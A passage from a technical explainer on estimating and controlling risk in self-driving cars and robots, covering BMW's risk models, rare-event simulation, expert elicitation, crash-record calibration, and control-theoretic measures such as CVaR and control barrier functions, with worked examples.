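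For each shared cause they find, the engineers estimate the sensors' miss rates separately from test data with and without it. They combine these rates in a Bayesian network, as in the rain example. Where several conditions tend to occur together, they fit a copula, a formula that links separate distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula in their example treats extreme values of two conditions as nearly independent, so it may underestimate the probability of the coincidences that cause accidents.

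This search covers only conditions that somebody listed or that the test fleet happened to meet. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that standard formulas for dependent failures also need a measure of how strong the dependence is, and that this is difficult to estimate from rare failures. Using different kinds of sensor and training them on separate data makes shared failures less likely, but nobody can tell from the design how much less likely.

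### From sensor errors to injuries

A missed detection does not always injure someone, so BMW uses Monte Carlo simulation to model what happens next. For each simulated encounter, the computer draws a speed, a vehicle type, three detection distances and a braking error from the fitted distributions. It then calculates whether the cars collide, at what speed, and how likely a severe injury is. The estimated risk is the average over many encounters.

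In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000, plus or minus about 1.1 in 100,000. Such encounters happen once in 50 hours, so the injury rate is about 1.1 per million hours. Human drivers in the example cause 0.15 such injuries per million hours. BMW requires the system to do better than human drivers at every level of injury, but this scenario alone produces about seven times the total rate allowed.

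The simulation also showed that most of the risk arose at high speed and that more accurate braking would have made little difference. Fleet data showed that vehicles usually protruded into the lane because of congestion in the adjacent lane. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, which brought the risk within the allowance. Werling and colleagues warn that the numbers are illustrative, but an engineer can learn that speed matters more than braking accuracy even from estimates that are wrong by a factor of two.

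The margin of 1.1 covers only the randomness of the simulation. Simulating ten million encounters would shrink it to about 0.1 but would not correct a wrong assumption about the sensors.

After release, BMW monitors its customers' cars for differences from the model. For example, a team works around the clock to review every case in which a car stopped itself because it could not continue safely. If the stops cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing within expected norms, but they give no mileage or crash figures.

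### Simulating rare failures

Engineers can run a simple model like the one above millions of times, but simulating the car's real software in a detailed virtual world is much slower. If the software fails once in 100,000 encounters, they would need about 10 million runs to see 100 failures, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20%.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose the car fails only when a low sun shines on a wet road, which happens in 1 encounter in 1,000, and it then fails 1 time in 100. Engineers who simulate only those encounters need 10,000 runs to see 100 failures. They then multiply the failure rate in those runs by 1/1,000 to get the rate across all encounters. Another method, splitting, copies the runs that come close to a crash and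 continues each copy with different random events, so the computer spends less time on uneventful driving.

Both methods can correctly estimate the failure probability in the simulator with far fewer runs. But if importance sampling concentrates on low sun while the car also fails in fog, it may miss the fog failures, and the estimate will still look precise because the low-sun failures give such similar results.

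The simulator can be wrong too. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a simulation replaces both the vehicle and its surroundings with estimates, and that errors in those estimates can lead engineers to severely underestimate the risk. The paper proposes that developers prove an upper limit on the failure rate instead of reporting a simulated average. Such a proof would be more informative, but it would still need a justified estimate of how often each situation occurs on real roads.

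That description can be least reliable for the events that matter most to safety. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, model a drive as a sequence of eight states, defined by whether the car is in an intersection, driving fast, and braking for a hazard. They estimated how quickly cars move between these states from recordings of human drivers. One change of state appeared 2,599 times, but the change from driving fast through an intersection to braking hard there appeared only twice. A rate based on two observations can easily be wrong by a factor of three, and this change leads into one of only two states in which a serious accident can happen in the model. Popov and colleagues use the data to illustrate the method and note that car companies have far more.

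### When there is nothing to count

A Bayesian network needs a probability for every row of every table. If a node has seven yes-or-no parents, its table has 2⁷ = 128 rows. A thousand test drives spread evenly would give about eight per row. Real drives are not spread evenly, so most rows for unusual combinations would have no data. Analysts usually fill these gaps by asking experts.

People are poor at judging small probabilities and tend to be overconfident. When experts give ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, the true value often falls outside them much more than 10% of the time. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a widely used remedy. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and contained the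 true answer about as often as they should. For a driverless car, the test questions might ask how often sensors missed cyclists in a trial that the experts have not seen. This method can identify overconfident experts, but skill at such questions may not carry over to estimating the probability of an accident that has never happened.

No expert can give 128 sensible answers either, so analysts use formulas that need fewer. One is the noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause can produce the failure on its own, independently of the others. If rain alone makes a sensor miss 10% of pedestrians and low sun alone makes it miss 20%, then together they make it miss

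1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

Seven causes need seven such numbers, plus one for failures without any of them.

Ranked nodes, which Norman Fenton and colleagues developed, suit variables such as "low, medium or high visibility". The analyst places each variable on a scale from 0 to 1, so that low is centred on 1/6, medium on 1/2 and high on 5/6. The expert gives each parent a weight. The child then follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, whose centre is the weighted average of its parents. Suppose that detection quality depends on visibility, with weight 3, and on the state of the sensors, with weight 1. With low visibility and excellent sensors, the centre is

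(3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6) / 4 = 1/3

which is on the border between low and medium. The expert also chooses the width of the curve. Seven parents then need eight numbers instead of 128 rows.

These shortcuts impose a pattern on the probabilities. A weighted average, for example, lets good sensors make up for bad visibility, even though the best camera is useless in thick fog. One version of the ranked node follows the worst parent more closely, but the analyst has to know to choose it. Neither a noisy-OR nor a weighted average would reproduce BMW's example, in which the angle had no effect at low speed and a large effect at high speed. It therefore makes sense to fill in most of the table with the formula and use the available tests on the few combinations where someone suspects an interaction.

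### Starting from a cautious belief

Engineers usually have some reason to expect a car to be safe before they test it, based on design reviews, component tests and experience with earlier versions. Popov and colleagues argue that a company needs this confidence before mass deployment, because it cannot practically do enough test driving to establish safety without it. Bayes' theorem can combine this confidence with test results, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, which nobody really has.

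Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London, developed a conservative Bayesian method in which the engineer states only part of a prior. For example, the engineer might be 90% confident that the car has at most one fatal crash per billion miles. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Suppose the target is at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The worst prior then puts the 90% at exactly one per billion and the other 10% just above the target, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After m million miles without a fatal crash, the confidence that the car meets the target is

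0.9e^(−m/1,000) / (0.9e^(−m/1,000) + 0.1e^(−m/100))

An engineer who starts out 90% confident reaches 95% after about 83 million miles, compared with 300 million under the 3/n rule. An engineer who starts out 50% confident needs about 330 million, slightly more than with no prior belief. Evidence about the design therefore reduces the driving required only if it is strong. The 90% must also be justified, and a company that wants to release its car has an obvious motive to overstate it.

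### What a software update does to old data

All these estimates describe the software version that engineers tested. BMW can still use part of the evidence after an update because it records everything the sensors receive during track tests. Engineers run the recordings through the new software and count the misses again, without repeating the tests.

This works well for detection, because the camera records the same image of a pedestrian whichever program processes it. It works less well for driving. If the new software would have braked two seconds earlier, the recording doesn't show what the camera would have recorded after that, so engineers need a simulator for the rest. Recordings also become less useful for testing when developers use them to fix problems. After enough corrections, the software may handle the pedestrians in the recordings and no others, so Werling and colleagues recommend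 keeping the final test data from developers. New sensors limit the use of old data more than new software does. The old fleet's records still show how often vehicles cut in, but not how well a new lidar detects them.

When estimating crash rates, an analyst can give less weight to miles driven on earlier software. 100 million old miles might count as 70 million after an update that seems minor, but as only 10 million after the driving network is retrained. Insurers have long combined old and new experience this way and call the weight credibility. The weight is again a judgement, though engineers can base it partly on how often the old and new software behave differently on the same recordings.

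A large fleet can also restart its count of miles with each new software release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so its cars drove nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. To show that a new release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury, or just under a month of driving. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 16 months, and Waymo would have released newer software by then.

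### Checking a risk model against accidents

One way to test a method is to give the same problem to several teams. In ASSURANCE, a European project that finished in the early 2000s, seven teams separately analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accident would occur differed by up to several orders of magnitude. The teams were experienced, and ammonia tanks are much better understood than neural networks. When estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one must be very far from the truth. Agreement would not have proved the teams right, however, since they could all have used the same wrong data.

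A better test is to compare predictions with what happened. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so we would expect about one accident. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where one tsunami led to melts in three reactors. If the team's rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. Even after half a century, then, the record is only mild evidence that the figure is too low for the world as a whole. It is an even weaker test of the study itself, which covered two American designs.

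Autonomous systems have a shorter history. ReSonAte's estimates matched crashes fairly well in a simulator, but that does not show they would match crashes on a road. Utne and colleagues did not validate their ship model, and the BMW paper does not compare predicted injury rates with observed ones. Waymo describes its crash record as a check on the process it uses to approve new software, but it publishes a comparison with human drivers. That comparison does not test predicted crash rates, because a car could be much safer than human drivers and still crash three times as often as its maker predicted.

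To calibrate a risk model, its makers would have to record their predictions before the driving begins and then compare them with the outcomes in each driving condition. Suppose a model predicts 10 crashes in rain and 40 in dry weather, and the cars then have 30 in rain and 20 in dry weather. The predicted total of 50 is correct, but a car that relied on the model would underestimate the risk in rain, when an accurate estimate matters most.

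If the model predicts ten crashes in some condition and the true rate is twice as high, the number observed will usually be high enough to reveal the error. At Waymo's current rates, ten crashes with any injury take about 15 million miles, but ten with a serious injury or death take about 900 million, or more than four years of driving. Splitting the miles by weather and software version makes the wait longer. Developers can check predictions about the early steps of an accident sooner, by comparing how often the system was predicted to miss pedestrians or brake late with how often it did. They would still have to estimate how often such events end in serious injury.

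Outsiders lack the data to do this work. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, and Waymo was the only company whose mileage the IIHS researchers could use. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which of 736 crashes were serious enough to compare with police records, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

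## How does control theory measure risk?

Control theory, the mathematics of guiding systems that change over time, measures risk to choose what a car in traffic should do in the next fraction of a second, not just to estimate how often it will crash. An engineer assigns a loss to every way a drive could turn out and uses a risk measure to turn the possible losses into one number. The controller then looks for actions that keep that number low, so the choice of risk measure can change which action the car takes.

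### From actions to losses

Control engineers often describe a system with random disturbances by an equation such as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at time t, such as the positions and speeds of the car and a pedestrian. The action uₜ might be a command to brake. The disturbance wₜ is whatever the controller does not choose, such as a slippery patch or the pedestrian's sudden turn. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

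The same policy leads to different drives under different disturbances, so its loss, written Z, has a distribution. Z can be a sum over the drive, such as damage plus delay. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) also suggests using the negative of the smallest distance to any obstacle, so that a closer pass counts as a larger loss.

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, sort the ways of comparing such distributions into three paradigms. The risk-neutral paradigm uses the average loss. The worst-case paradigm uses the largest loss that disturbances within set bounds could cause. The risk-averse paradigm lies between them, giving extra weight to bad outcomes without considering only the worst.

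Both extremes have problems on the road. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, point out that a passenger would not be reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average. But a car that had to avoid a crash under all circumstances would have to stay parked. Wang and Chapman consider worst-case methods suitable when engineers know the bounds on the disturbances fairly well, the bounds do not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Aerospace engineers have had great success with these methods. A pedestrian's behaviour is harder to bound usefully, because almost anyone on the pavement could step into the road.

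A controller that minimises the probability of a crash is risk-neutral, though it may sound risk-averse. That probability is an average in which every crash counts as 1 and every other drive as 0, so a scraped bumper counts the same as a death.

### Two manoeuvres

The following definitions use a share α of the worst cases, such as 5%.

- Expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities: E[Z] = Σ pᵢzᵢ.
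- A chance constraint limits the probability of a loss above some level z: P(Z > z) ≤ α. It sets a requirement and does not rank the policies that meet it.
- Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α: VaR(Z) = min {z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α}.
- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share α of cases: CVaR(Z) = min over s of {s + E[max(Z − s, 0)]/α}.
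- Worst-case loss is the largest loss considered possible: max Z.

Suppose the car can get past an obstruction in two ways. Manoeuvre A has a 1% chance of a loss of 100, and manoeuvre B has a 10% chance of a loss of 12. Otherwise neither causes any loss.

| | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1.2 | A |
| Chance of any loss, with a limit of 5% | 1% | 10% | A |
| Value-at-risk at 95% | 0 | 12 | A |
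| CVaR over the worst 5% | 20 | 12 | B |
| Worst-case loss | 100 | 12 | B |

For A, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 1% with a loss of 100 and another 4% with no loss:

(0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20

For B, every case in the worst 5% has a loss of 12, so the average is 12.

A's value-at-risk is 0 because 99% of cases have no loss. If the rare loss were 10,000 instead of 100, A's value-at-risk would still be 0 and A would still meet the chance constraint, but its CVaR would rise from 20 to 2,000. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as touching an obstacle, but not for losses that vary in size.

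The choice also depends on the threshold and the share of worst cases considered. A chance constraint that allowed losses above 50 in at most 0.5% of cases would reject A and accept B. CVaR over the worst 10% of cases is 10 for A and 12 for B, so a car minimising it would choose A. Below a share of about 8.3%, the car would choose B, so an engineer who reports that the car minimises CVaR also needs to report the share to show which manoeuvre it would choose.

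### Conditions for a sensible risk measure

In finance, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a risk measure ρ. A measure that meets all four is coherent.

| Condition | Formula | What it means for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A manoeuvre that never costs more is never riskier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain toll of 5 adds 5 to the risk |
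| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | Changing dollars to cents multiplies the risk by 100 |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two cars together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should follow such rules too. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that asks an owner to deposit enough money to cover the losses a robot may cause. The size of the deposit measures the robot's risk, and the axioms describe how a sensible agency would set it. They add two more conditions. If two losses always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of their separate deposits. Two robots with the same distribution of losses should also need the same deposit.

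Some popular measures fail these tests, including one that adds the variance of the loss to its average. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has equally likely losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same four situations. The first controller's loss is never higher, but its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second. A robot using this measure would choose the second controller because its losses vary less.

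Value-at-risk fails only subadditivity. Suppose two cars each have an independent 4% chance of a loss of 100. At the 95% level, each car's value-at-risk is 0, but the chance that at least one has a loss is 7.8%, so their combined value-at-risk is 100. An agency that set deposits this way would require nothing from two separate owners but 100 from one owner with both cars. CVaR avoids this problem because it is 80 for each car and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

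Wang and Chapman found that exponential utility is the most common risk-averse measure in research on autonomous systems. It can be written as (1/λ) ln E[e^(λZ)], where Z is the loss and a larger λ gives more weight to large losses. The measure lacks positive homogeneity, which means that scaling all losses by a positive constant doesn't always scale the risk by the same amount. In one of their examples, doubling all losses raises the risk from 1.865 to 3.81 instead of 3.73. The same controller could therefore make different choices if an engineer entered the losses in cents instead of dollars and left λ unchanged.

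Coherent measures also give some protection against wrong probabilities, because each one equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the set includes every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the analyst estimated. If A's accident had a probability of 20% instead of 1%, its expected loss would be 20, which is its CVaR. This protection is useful for a learned component whose failure rate nobody knows well. Because 20 times zero is zero, it does not help with an accident that the analyst gave zero probability.

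The case for the axioms is weaker in some applications. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity makes sense for low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot may have to stay upright while keeping its eyes on a target. It cannot do the two tasks separately, so the sum of their separate risks has no clear meaning. Their argument also requires every loss, including an injury, to have a price. They defend positive homogeneity as a change of units, but an accident that kills ten people instead of one is a larger loss, not the same loss in different units, and many people would consider it more than ten times as bad.

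The axioms also leave many risk measures to choose from. Expected loss, CVaR and worst-case loss satisfy all six but give different results for A and B. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a measure from how people judge risks in the same kind of task. Wang and Chapman think the right measure depends on the application. For a car on an ordinary drive, they suggest penalising variation in its distance from the planned path, while in a collision the occupants' peak acceleration may matter more.

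### Choosing a plan and then abandoning it

CVaR can recommend a plan before a trip and a different one during it, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the car meets the obstruction on only 1 trip in 5 and has no losses on the others. Before setting off, it compares a plan to use A at the obstruction with a plan to use B. The first leads to a loss of 100 on 0.2% of trips, and the second to a loss of 12 on 2% of trips. CVaR over the worst 5% of trips is

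- A: 0.002 × 100 / 0.05 = 4
- B: 0.02 × 12 / 0.05 = 4.8

So the car plans to use A. When it reaches the obstruction and recalculates, CVaR is 20 for A and 12 for B, so it switches to B.

The ranking reverses because the worst 5% now refers to a different group. Before the trip, it means the worst 5% of all trips, and most trips have no loss under either plan. At the obstruction, it means the worst 5% of encounters, which is only 1% of all trips, so rare large losses make up more of the group. Expected loss does not cause such reversals. Plan A has the lower expected loss both before the trip (0.2 against 0.24) and at the obstruction (1 against 1.2).

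Majumdar and Pavone call such behaviour irrational and give the reverse case, in which a robot rejects a plan at the start that it would accept in either of the situations it could reach one step later. But an operator who cares about the worst 5% of all trips has a reason to choose A and stick to it. Someone already facing the obstruction has less reason to care about the trips on which it would not have appeared.

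Sticking to the original goal also takes a lot of computation. Whether a new loss puts a trip among the worst 5% depends on the losses so far, so the controller may need to know the trip's history as well as the present state. A common solution, which Wang and Chapman describe, is to add a variable summarising the past to the state. In their earlier simulations of a stormwater system, optimising exponential utility took 10 minutes on 30 processor cores, while optimising CVaR took 136 hours. They had not written the code for speed, but a difference this large matters for a car.

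The alternative is to apply the measure one step at a time, starting from the end. For losses Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ in three successive steps, the nested risk is

ρ₀(Z₀ + ρ₁(Z₁ + ρ₂(Z₂)))

where each inner measure gives the risk as seen from that later step. A nested measure never leads the car to change its mind without new information, and the controller needs to know only the present state. In the example, the car would plan to use B from the start, because B has the lower CVaR at the obstruction. The risk before the trip would then be 12, since the obstruction appears on 20% of trips and so fills the whole of the worst 5%.

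But 12 is no longer plan B's average loss in the worst 5% of trips, which is 4.8. Taking the worst 5% of the worst 5% makes the measure more cautious than its label suggests, and over hundreds of steps the result can approach the worst case. Both papers acknowledge that nested measures are hard to interpret. This is a drawback if a regulator has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### Keeping the car inside a safe region

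An engineer can also limit what a controller may do, without asking it to minimise risk. A control barrier function, h, is positive or zero in states that count as safe and negative in the others. For a car near a pedestrian, h could be the distance between them minus 3 metres. The controller may then use only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. The closer the car is to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach that edge. If κ is 1 per second, a car 13 metres from the pedestrian has h = 10 and may approach at up to 10 metres per second. At 5 metres, h = 2 and the limit is 2 metres per second. At 3 metres, the car may not get any closer. If the condition always holds, h can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

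In practice, a safety filter enforces the condition. Another controller, which can be a learned component, proposes an action, and the filter finds the closest action that meets the condition:

minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh

If the proposed action is safe by this test, the filter does not change it. For many vehicles the condition is a linear limit on the action, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second. The filter can be part of a barrier in a bowtie diagram, together with the sensors it relies on and the brakes that carry out its commands. The control barrier function alone is not a barrier in that sense, despite its name.

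There may be no action that meets the condition. A car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot drop to 10 instantly, so a useful function must allow for braking distance. Even then, a pedestrian may step out too close for the car to stop. Engineers therefore often add slack, which lets the filter break the condition at a penalty, so that the computer always returns an action. The safety guarantee does not hold when the filter uses slack.

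### Allowing for chance

An ordinary filter assumes that the car will move as predicted. If wind, ice or sensor errors intervene, the real h after the next step can be lower than the filter expected. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, replace the predicted value with a coherent risk measure of it. With CVaR, the condition is

average of h(xₜ₊₁) over the worst 5% of disturbances ≥ γh(xₜ)

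for some γ between 0 and 1. Because h is large when the car is safe, its worst values are the lowest ones.

Suppose h is now 10 metres and γ is 0.9, so the next value has to be at least 9. If the filter applies this limit only to the average outcome, the car may move 1 metre closer. If the error in the car's next position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is about 0.41 metres below the prediction. A filter that applies the limit to this lower average needs a predicted value of at least 9.41, so the car may move only 0.59 metres closer.

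That calculation requires the exact shape of the distribution. Kishida (2023), in *A Risk-Aware Control*, instead uses worst-case CVaR, the highest CVaR of any distribution with the same mean and covariance. This requires less knowledge of the disturbances but makes the car more cautious. In the example, the allowance rises to 0.87 metres, so the car may move only 0.13 metres closer.

Singletary and colleagues simulated a moving cart that carried a pole and was supposed to stay on one side of a line. A filter based on the average often let the cart cross the line. A filter based on CVaR over the worst 1% kept it on the safe side for the whole run they show. The method mathematically guarantees only that the nested risk of h stays on the safe side of zero, not that the cart will never cross the line.

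A limit on each step also says little about a whole drive. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, show that if each step keeps the risk of breaking the condition to at most β, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

(1 − β)ᴷ

With β at 5% and ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 10 seconds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The real probability is usually much higher, because a car that breaks the condition once may still be far from a collision. But to guarantee 99% over those 10 seconds, β would have to be about 1 in 10,000. An engineer would then need to know what the most extreme 1 in 10,000 disturbances look like, which requires a lot of data or a strong assumption about the shape of the distribution.

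### A car among pedestrians

Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested such filters in 1,500 simulated runs. A car followed a recorded route while one, two or three pedestrians crossed its path. The car's estimate of its own position was accurate to within about 0.1 metres, but each pedestrian could be anywhere in a square box extending between 1 and 5 metres on each side of the measured position.

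The main controller used model predictive control, which plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A filter then adjusted its commands to keep the car at least 3 metres from pedestrians. The ordinary filter treated each measured position as correct. The CVaR filters drew 10 possible positions for the car and 10 for the pedestrian at each step, then considered all 100 pairs. A run counted as a success if the car never came within 2.8 metres of a pedestrian.

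The results for the largest box, from 300 runs, were as follows. The distances, path errors and times are averages over successful runs only.

| Filter | Success | Closest distance to a pedestrian | Distance from planned path | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| CVaR, no slack | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| CVaR, with slack | 97% | 12.0 m | 4.3 m | 75 ms |
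| CVaR, varying share | 84% | 7.3 m | 5.0 m | 77 ms |
| Switching when no solution is found | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
| Switching when the margin is small | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

The ordinary filter failed in a third of the runs. The two CVaR filters with a fixed share failed in 2% or 3%, but they kept the car about twice as far from pedestrians and took much longer to compute. All three filters that used CVaR throughout were too slow, because filters of this kind typically run 20 to 50 times a second, which leaves 20 to 50 milliseconds for each step.

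Chang and colleagues therefore designed the two switching filters in the last rows, which use the ordinary filter until a monitor detects trouble and then change to CVaR. One version switches as soon as any of the last five steps has too small a safety margin. Across all three pedestrian scenarios, it used CVaR in only 2.7% of steps, so most of the improvement came from being cautious at a few critical moments. The difference between 96% and 98% is only six runs in 300, which could easily be chance.

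The experiment is weaker evidence for CVaR itself than the table suggests. The team fixed the threshold s in the CVaR formula at zero. Without slack, the condition then holds only if all 100 sampled pairs meet it, so the most successful filter in effect used the worst case among its samples instead of an average over the worst 5%. The ordinary filter made no allowance for errors in the pedestrians' positions, and the team did not report testing it with a larger safe distance, such as 6 metres instead of 3. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the risk measure and how much from staying further away. The CVaR filters were also given the true size of the box, which a real car would have to estimate.

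CVaR did not help in a denser crowd. Wang and colleagues simulated a small robot crossing a square 12 metres wide among 20 moving obstacles that did not make way for it. The robot reached its goal in 57.0% of runs with an ordinary filter and in 54.6% with a CVaR filter at a fixed risk level. With 500 runs each, that difference is too small to mean much. In such a crowd, often no action satisfies the filter, and making the filter more cautious does not change that. Chang's car, by contrast, had room to drive around its pedestrians.

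The success rate rose to 97.0% when a neural network learned to propose the robot's movements and to set both the risk level and an extra safety distance for each obstacle. Varying the distance helped more than varying the risk level. The learned controller succeeded in 80.4% of runs without a filter and in 84.8% with a filter whose risk level and distance were fixed. Success was 85.4% when the network could vary only the risk level, and 92.0% when it could vary only the distance. The permitted risk was 0.5 per step, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe, (1 − β)ᴷ, is close to zero over a run of several seconds. The 97.0% is therefore a measured result with little support from the guarantee.

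### What an engineer has to supply

These methods need a model of how the vehicle moves and what disturbs it. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a test in which a four-legged robot crossed a sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. An ordinary filter, which assumed no disturbance, consistently let the robot slide out of the safe area. To set up a filter that allowed for the slope, the researchers first recorded 5,000 steps on the same ramp, but a car cannot collect such data on every icy road before driving on it.

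The filter also depends on an accurate estimate of the vehicle's position, because the condition can hold for the estimated position even when the real vehicle is in a collision. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), a robot of the same type estimated its own position and underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%. In several of ten trials, the ordinary filter corrected the robot's course too little, and in one of them the robot walked into an obstacle that it had calculated to be further ahead.

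Some newer methods assume less about disturbances. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) studies a simulated robot whose disturbances change over time and have an unknown typical size. The method repeatedly checks during operation whether the safety margin is large enough. The simulation still assumes that the disturbances have an upper limit and are equally likely to push the robot in any direction.

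Someone also has to decide how large each loss is. If an engineer valued B's loss at 25 instead of 12, CVaR over the worst 5% would be 20 for A and 25 for B, which would favour A. Engineers cannot use the mathematics to determine whether a broken leg should count as 12 or 25, or how it compares with a late arrival. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting the losses until the robot behaves well can produce irrational behaviour in other situations.

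A control barrier function involves a similar choice, because it protects only against what it measures. On the flooded road in San Antonio, a function based on the distance to other vehicles and pedestrians would have stayed positive while the car drove into the water. For the function to account for the water, an engineer would have had to recognise deep water as a hazard, perhaps through STPA, and then find a way for the car to measure its depth.

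## How do accident models compare with control-theoretic risk measures?

A controller can minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR) only if it has a probability for each possible loss. Accident models, such as bowties and Bayesian networks, can supply those probabilities. A risk measure then turns them into a number the controller can use to compare actions. Control barrier functions also help the controller choose, by ruling out some actions.

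| | Bowtie | Bayesian network | Risk measures and control barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does a threat get past every barrier? | How likely is each outcome under these conditions, and what probably caused it? | Which action is best, or at least acceptable, now? |
| Inputs | Threat rates and barrier failure probabilities | Arrows and a conditional probability table for each variable | A model of motion, a distribution of disturbances, and a loss or a safe region |
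| Output | An accident rate | A probability for each state of each variable | A ranking of actions, or the nearest action that passes a test |
| Usual timescale | Months or years between revisions, milliseconds if software does the sum | The same range | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Component faults | Barrier failures and escalation factors | Variables of their own | Often left out, or treated as disturbances |
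| Human action | A threat or part of a barrier | A variable with an estimated error rate | Mostly the movements of people nearby |
| Guarantee | None | None, though the results follow exactly from the tables | A limit on the risk of leaving the safe region, if the model is right |
| Typical blind spot | Shared causes and feedback | Missing arrows and guessed tables | Anything missing from the loss or the safe region |

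Control theory offers stronger guarantees than accident models do, but accident models are better at representing people. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that at least one human action contributed to 54.2% of the marine accidents and incidents that investigators examined in the EU and the wider European Economic Area between 2015 and 2024. A filter for an unmanned ship may predict where a kayaker will go, but it normally has no variable for a supervisor on shore who reacts too late or a mechanic who left the radar misaligned. An analyst can add either to a bowtie diagram in a few minutes, though estimating the probability takes longer.

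### A distribution and a way to rank it

Suppose a ship can enter a harbour by two routes. On the first, it has a 2% chance of hitting one boat. On the second, it has a 1% chance of drifting into a row of moored boats and hitting three. An accident model could supply both distributions, but the choice of route also depends on the risk measure:

| | First route | Second route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
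| Expected number of collisions | 0.02 | 0.03 | First |
| Probability of any collision | 2% | 1% | Second |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 1 | 3 | First |

*Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) applies the same three measures to a single prediction of where obstacles will be. It recommends CVaR when the rare cases with many collisions matter most.

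A good risk measure cannot correct errors in the accident model. In the earlier choice between two manoeuvres, manoeuvre A had the lower expected loss, based on a 1% chance of a loss of 100. If the analyst had overlooked a common cause such as rain, and the true chance was 2.8%, A's expected loss would be 2.8, compared with 1.2 for B. The car would then choose A even though B had the lower expected loss.

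The two steps can overlap, because an engineer can build caution into the distribution instead of the measure. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, do this for self-driving cars. They argue that software trained on ordinary traffic underestimates how often people jaywalk or run red lights. CVaR would give such behaviour more weight, but it could also ignore everything that pedestrians normally do and make the car too timid. So they keep expected loss as the measure and take a share w of the predictions from a version of the software that they steer towards collisions with the car's plan:

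expected loss = (1 − w) × average over normal predictions + w × average over hostile predictions

The car then takes both kinds of behaviour into account. But w is a setting, not an estimate of how often people jaywalk, so the mixed distribution can no longer be used to calculate an accident rate. A regulator who wants an accident rate would have to start from the unaltered predictions and correct them in some other way.

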